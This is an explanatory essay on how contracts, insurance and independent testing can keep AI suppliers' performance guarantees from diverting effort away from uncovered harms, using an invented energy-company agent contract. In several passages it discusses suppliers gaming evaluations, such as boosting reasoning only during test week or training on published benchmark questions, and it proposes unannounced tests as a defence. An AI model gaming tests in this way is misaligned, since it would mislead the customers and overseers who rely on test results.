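Insurers have tried to influence software companies before, by selling cover against hacking and data theft. Critics think the results should lower expectations for AI insurance. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, 2025) draws on that history, and *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) makes a broader case.

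Trout accepts that, as critics have documented, insurers have charged too little to win customers, failed to work together, and encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Trout also cites *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, as evidence that insurers have sometimes helped companies avoid liability by legal manoeuvring. Privilege keeps communications with lawyers confidential, so a company that puts an investigation under its lawyers' control may protect itself in court but make it harder for anyone else to learn from the accident.

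Evidence that insured companies have better security wouldn't answer this criticism. Suppose 80% of insured companies require a second proof of identity at login, compared with 60% of uninsured ones. Insurers might have caused the difference by demanding it. But careful companies may also be more likely to buy insurance, and Trout notes that in some markets anxious people are more likely to buy it. To credit the insurers, a researcher would need to know how many companies added the second check because an insurer asked for it, and what their security staff stopped doing to make time, since an insurer's checklist can divert effort just as a customer's guarantee can.

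Trout and colleagues point to two better precedents. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. The Closed Claims Project collected records of medical malpractice claims and used them to develop advice that, according to Trout and colleagues, helped reduce deaths sharply. Both studied how accidents happened, whereas a weak audit might check only whether a company had the right documents.

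Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose small overlap crash test at first covered only the driver's side. Insurers have a reason to want the passenger's side tested too, because they also pay for passengers' injuries. AI insurers will have a similar reason to test how agents treat people in distress if courts start awarding damages when agents treat them badly. They will have little reason to test whether agents manipulate people with true statements while nobody can recover money for it.

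## How can a guarantee be written to reduce the diversion of effort?

A customer can ask for more protection than a court or an insurer would provide. If the energy company worries that its agent will manipulate householders with true statements, it can require tests for manipulation before it signs. Such terms usually mean a higher price or a weaker incentive to maintain uptime, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

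### What to measure and how much to charge for it

The simplest change is to make the penalties smaller. In the multitask model, this reduces the diversion of effort, but it also reduces the gain in uptime and accuracy. If work on uptime and accuracy doesn't compete with work on preventing uncovered harms, the customer loses some of that gain even though there was no diversion to reduce.

Gradual penalties are also safer than sudden ones. If the 44th minute of downtime in a month costs the supplier £5,000, the supplier may pull engineers off all other work to avoid that minute. If the penalty is £100 a minute, the supplier has much less reason to do so.

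The choice of measure can matter more than the size of the penalty. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the study calculated how often a single answer was right and how likely a model was to answer all four variants correctly four times each, for a total of 16 right answers.

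The five most consistent models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 tries right 86% of the time. The table shows three models, one of them at two levels of reasoning.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high reasoning | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low reasoning | 90.9% | 63.1% |

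A contract that requires 95% on one try treats the first three rows as equally good. If it requires only 90%, a supplier using Gemini 4 Carbon could cut the model's reasoning from an average of 6,616 tokens per answer to 29 and owe nothing. The customer would lose 17 percentage points of consistency, which the contract doesn't cover.

These figures would be too pessimistic for the energy company's agent. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But the difference between the two measures matters for safety advice, because many householders will ask about gas leaks in different words, and they all need a correct answer.

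### Covering more kinds of harm

A customer could ask for something closer to an all-risk policy, with a broad promise and a list of exceptions. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document for public bodies, is a partial example. It requires the supplier to look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from predictable misuse, and to reduce them as far as technically feasible. The supplier must keep doing this throughout the contract, and must correct the system immediately if it has reason to think the system falls short.

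Vague promises can discourage box-ticking. Scott and Triantis argued that they lead parties to fulfil the spirit of a contract, as Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) note in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. But vague promises are harder to apply. The commentary *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* criticises the official guidance for barely explaining how to put the European clauses into practice. The clauses also let the supplier judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which removes much of the benefit of the broad wording.

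A more precise option is to name further measures that must not get worse. For example, before signing, the customer could test how the agent treats distressed people, then repeat the test every quarter and object if the result falls. Some evidence suggests that adding a measure helps. The gap in chlamydia screening in California shrank once insurers began paying for screening, and carmakers strengthened the passenger's side after IIHS said it might rate that side.

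Random variation in test results makes such a clause harder to write. Suppose the agent handles 88% of 400 test messages well before signing, and the contract allows a fall of up to five percentage points. If the agent hasn't changed, the supplier has less than a 2% chance of failing the next test by bad luck. The test would almost always detect a true fall of ten points, but it would miss a true fall of five about half the time. The clause also does nothing about existing neglect, so a supplier whose agent treated distressed people badly before signing can carry on as before.

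### Tests the supplier can't rehearse

When people know the day of a test, they can concentrate their effort on that day. Some American air pollution monitors run only one day in three or one day in six, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published on its website. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared the one-in-six-day schedule with satellite data and found significantly worse air on the days without monitoring. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the limit. This fits the multitask model's prediction that effort responds most near the trigger.

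The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher when monitors that run every third day were off, and about 4% higher when daily monitors were off. The inspectors warned that local agencies could switch monitors off when they expected bad air, but found no proof of cheating at any particular site. They recommended restricting access to the monitoring schedule and checking the monitors against other measurements, and the EPA agreed to both.

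A customer who tests at random times and changes the questions can stop an AI supplier from making the agent reason more only during test week. Kelly and colleagues publish only 112 of their 544 questions to stop developers from training models on the rest.

Ederer and colleagues studied a subtler kind of secrecy, in which the supplier knows both measures but not which will count more. Suppose the energy company gives scores out of 100 for accuracy and for the treatment of distressed people, and pays a quarterly bonus of £100 per point of their weighted average. After the quarter, a coin toss decides which score gets 80% of the weight. A supplier that scores 90 and 50 earns either £8,200 or £5,800, which averages £7,000. One that scores 70 on both is certain to earn £7,000, so a supplier that dislikes risk will prefer balanced work.

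The supplier will charge more for bearing the added uncertainty. In Ederer and colleagues' model, the method is worthwhile only if the supplier dislikes risk enough, the customer needs both kinds of work, and the customer can't tell which kind the supplier finds easier. A large model provider would hardly notice a swing of £2,400 on one contract, so the coin toss would do more to balance a small supplier's work.

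### Who judges what nobody can count?

Assessing some harms requires human judgement. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, tested incentives based on such judgement in 234 private schools in Pakistan. They randomly assigned schools to give every teacher a 5% raise, or a raise of 0% to 10% that depended either on pupils' test results or on a manager's assessment.

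Performance pay based on test results and performance pay based on managers' judgement both raised test scores by 0.09 standard deviations. But the test-based pay also made pupils enjoy learning less and made more of them want to change schools, while the judgement-based pay had a small positive effect on their social and emotional development. This is unusually direct evidence that using judgement can protect work that a test doesn't measure, without a smaller gain in test scores.

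The result depended on which manager did the judging, and the researchers couldn't detect any effect of judgement-based pay under the worst fifth of managers. The managers also worked in the same schools as the teachers and could watch them all year, while an outside panel would see only a sample of the agent's conversations.

An independent panel must also not depend on the supplier for money. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 plants. Under the existing system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had another agency repeat some of the auditors'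 measurements without warning. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

These changes cut false reports by 80%, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed. A customer that wants the same benefit should copy all of them, including the unannounced checks, instead of relying only on a rule against conflicts of interest.

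### Reports, engineers' time and dates for revision

GM's dealers recorded stalling cars for years while GM classed the fault as an annoyance. A duty to report harm should therefore apply whether or not the harm fits a category. In a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, proposed letting them report concerns "without requiring incident classification". The supplier would have seven days to disclose any change it identified that materially weakened safeguards or made answers less truthful.

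A reporting duty can backfire if every report costs the supplier money, because the supplier will then look less hard for problems. The duty works better if an honest report leads to an investigation and the supplier pays only for concealment.

The customer could also reserve part of the supplier's engineering time for uncovered harms. In the earlier example with ten engineers, such a clause would force the supplier to take both extra engineers from new features. This addresses diversion directly, but little evidence supports it, and it controls hours instead of results. The supplier could assign its weakest engineers to the reserved time or relabel ordinary work as safety work.

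Any list of measures will go out of date. Kelly and colleagues expect people to demand more of AI models as the models improve, and want tests of basic reliability to be updated continually. If the contract sets a date for revising the list, the customer can add harms that have appeared since signing. The supplier can also use the revision to ask for easier targets, so the contract should keep the old terms in force unless both sides agree to change them.

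Finally, credits should not be the only remedy when someone is hurt. An exclusive-remedy clause may stop the energy company from recovering what it pays to an injured customer. Exempting injuries from that clause puts more of the cost on the supplier, which can fix the agent. The supplier will need insurance against these claims and will pass on the premium.

### The invented contract, redrafted

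Suppose the energy company pays its supplier £50,000 a month. The redraft below uses every remedy except the coin toss.

| Subject | Original contract | Redrafted contract |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 99.9% a month, with a £5,000 credit for a miss | Same target, with £100 for each minute beyond 43, up to £2,500. Passing a dangerous question to a person doesn't count as downtime |
| Accuracy | 500 random answers, with £1,000 for each error beyond the tenth | Same sample. A dangerous error counts as ten points and any other as one, with £500 for each point beyond the tenth |
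| Consistency | Nothing | 50 safety questions, each in four wordings and asked four times. The agent must get all 16 answers right on at least 45 questions |
| Distress, manipulation, unequal treatment and privacy | Nothing | 400 test messages on each subject every quarter. No result may fall more than five points below its level before signing |
| Secrecy | Nothing | The company discloses subjects and pass marks, but not the messages or the dates |
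| Panel | Nothing | Three outsiders, drawn at random from an agreed list and paid from a joint fund, read 60 conversations a month. Other reviewers recheck one in five |
| Reporting | Nothing | The supplier reports any serious harm within 72 hours and investigates within 30 days. An honest report costs it nothing |
| Engineers | Nothing | Two of the supplier's ten engineers work on uncovered harms for the first year |
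| Failed safety tests or poor panel reports | Nothing | The supplier has 60 days to correct the problem, after which the company may leave without a fee |
| Other foreseeable harms to householders | The supplier disclaims all other warranties | The supplier must take reasonable steps to prevent them, except harms caused by the company's own wrong data |
| Revision | Nothing | Every six months. The old terms continue unless both sides agree |
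| Injury | Credits are the only remedy | Credits are the only remedy for missed uptime and accuracy targets. The supplier covers the company's losses from injury claims, up to £5 million |

The new accuracy clause changes what the supplier should fix first. In the typical sample of 16 errors described earlier, replacing the old list of office hours would save the supplier £6,000 under the original contract, and correcting the advice about gas leaks would save £1,000. Under the new clause, if only the gas advice is dangerous, replacing the list would save £3,000 and correcting the gas advice would save £5,000.

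For April's sample, which included the advice to relight a boiler, the supplier would now have 18 points and owe £4,000 instead of nothing. But a single dangerous error in the sample can cost the supplier £5,000, so payments depend more on luck. The two companies also need to agree on a list of dangerous errors, and the panel would decide doubtful cases.

The consistency clause is much stricter than it looks. An agent that errs at random in 2% of its answers just meets the original accuracy promise, but it would get all 16 answers right on only about 36 of the 50 safety questions. To average 45 of the 50, it would need to be right 99.3% of the time.

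The panel is fairly cheap. If each member spends ten minutes on each conversation, the monthly reading takes 30 hours. At £50 an hour, that costs £1,500, or 3% of the fee, before rechecking. Writing fresh test messages every quarter and judging the answers would probably cost more.

### How to detect diversion

To detect diversion, a customer needs the supplier's records from before and after signing, and preferably those of a similar supplier that gave no guarantee. The "before" period should end when negotiations start, because the supplier may begin reassigning staff before it signs. The figures in this table are invented.

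| Sign | With a guarantee, before and after | Without one, same dates | Difference in the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time on uncovered harms | 20%, then 12% | 18%, then 17% | 7 points lower |
| Typical age of unresolved reports about those harms | 20 days, then 45 | 22 days, then 30 | 17 days older |
| Reports of harm outside the failure definition, per 100,000 conversations | 12, then 18 | 11, then 16 | 1 more |
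| Good answers on tests the contract doesn't mention | 88%, then 82% | 87%, then 86% | 5 points lower |

Staff time is the most direct sign of diversion. Andrabi and Brown reviewed 6,800 hours of classroom video and found that teachers paid by test results spent five times as much class time on test preparation. But an AI supplier's time records are easier to manipulate than a video. Time spent on uncovered harms can also fall for a good reason, such as a new tool that does the work faster.

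The age of unresolved reports shows whether problems are waiting longer, unless staff close reports without fixing the problems. Incident reports are the hardest to interpret. Their number may rise because more people are getting hurt or because the energy company has made complaining easier, and it falls if the supplier stops looking for incidents.

Results on outside tests come closest to measuring harm, and they are hard to manipulate if no payment depends on them and the supplier doesn't know the questions. If staff time falls but these results don't get worse, effort has moved without obvious damage to householders. If staff time and test results both fall by much more than at the comparison supplier, the guarantee is a likely cause, though suppliers that agree to guarantees may differ from those that don't.

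The energy company would struggle to find a good comparison. An insurer that covers many suppliers could find a better one, and could even run an experiment. If 40 suppliers wanted a performance warranty, it could randomly choose 20 to start immediately, start the rest six months later, and give all 40 the same outside tests. A regulator could require records from suppliers with and without guarantees, and check them against measurements that no supplier controls. When the EPA's inspectors accounted for offline days, 18% of the monitoring sites with worse air on those days went from meeting the standard to failing it.

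### Would suppliers accept these terms?

Suppliers have already objected to similar ideas in the draft GSA clause, which lets the government test a system at any time with its own benchmarks and keep them secret. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, told GSA that suppliers couldn't know whether they were complying, and it expects them to raise their prices or stop bidding. It accepts that publishing the exact tests would let companies build systems just to pass them, so it asks for a fixed general description of the tests and reasonable time to correct failures.

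The redraft largely meets that request by disclosing subjects and pass marks and allowing 60 days for corrections. The objection is also stronger against GSA than it would be against the energy company, because GSA's tests can cover political neutrality. The two sides may disagree about the right answer there, but they are much less likely to disagree about whether to relight a boiler during a gas leak.

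Small suppliers often can't control the underlying model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argues in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that companies building on someone else's model can't guarantee its neutrality or force its developer to disclose information. The coalition wants to excuse these companies when the developer refuses to cooperate. That is reasonable when the supplier's duty is to hand over the developer's records, but too generous when the agent gives a dangerous answer, because the supplier could test the agent and choose another model.

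Both groups represent sellers, and they are predicting higher prices, not measuring them. GSA has relaxed some of its terms. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June version caps what suppliers owe for shutting down a failed system, and that they owe it only if they fail to fix the problem after written notice. The June version keeps the secret benchmarks.

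Adding measures to a contract can also increase gaming. Ederer and colleagues describe how American law schools responded to a ranking with published weights. Some admitted fewer full-time students to raise their typical entrance score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. The energy company should therefore keep some tests outside the contract, even after adding several to it.

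A supplier may refuse to sign, or offer the agent with no guarantee. Having no guarantee would remove any diversion of effort, but also the extra work on uptime and accuracy that a guarantee encourages. A customer with little bargaining power could start with the changes that cost the supplier least, such as smaller uptime credits and heavier weights for dangerous errors. If the supplier's terms allow testing, the customer can also test how the agent treats distressed people without asking for a new clause.
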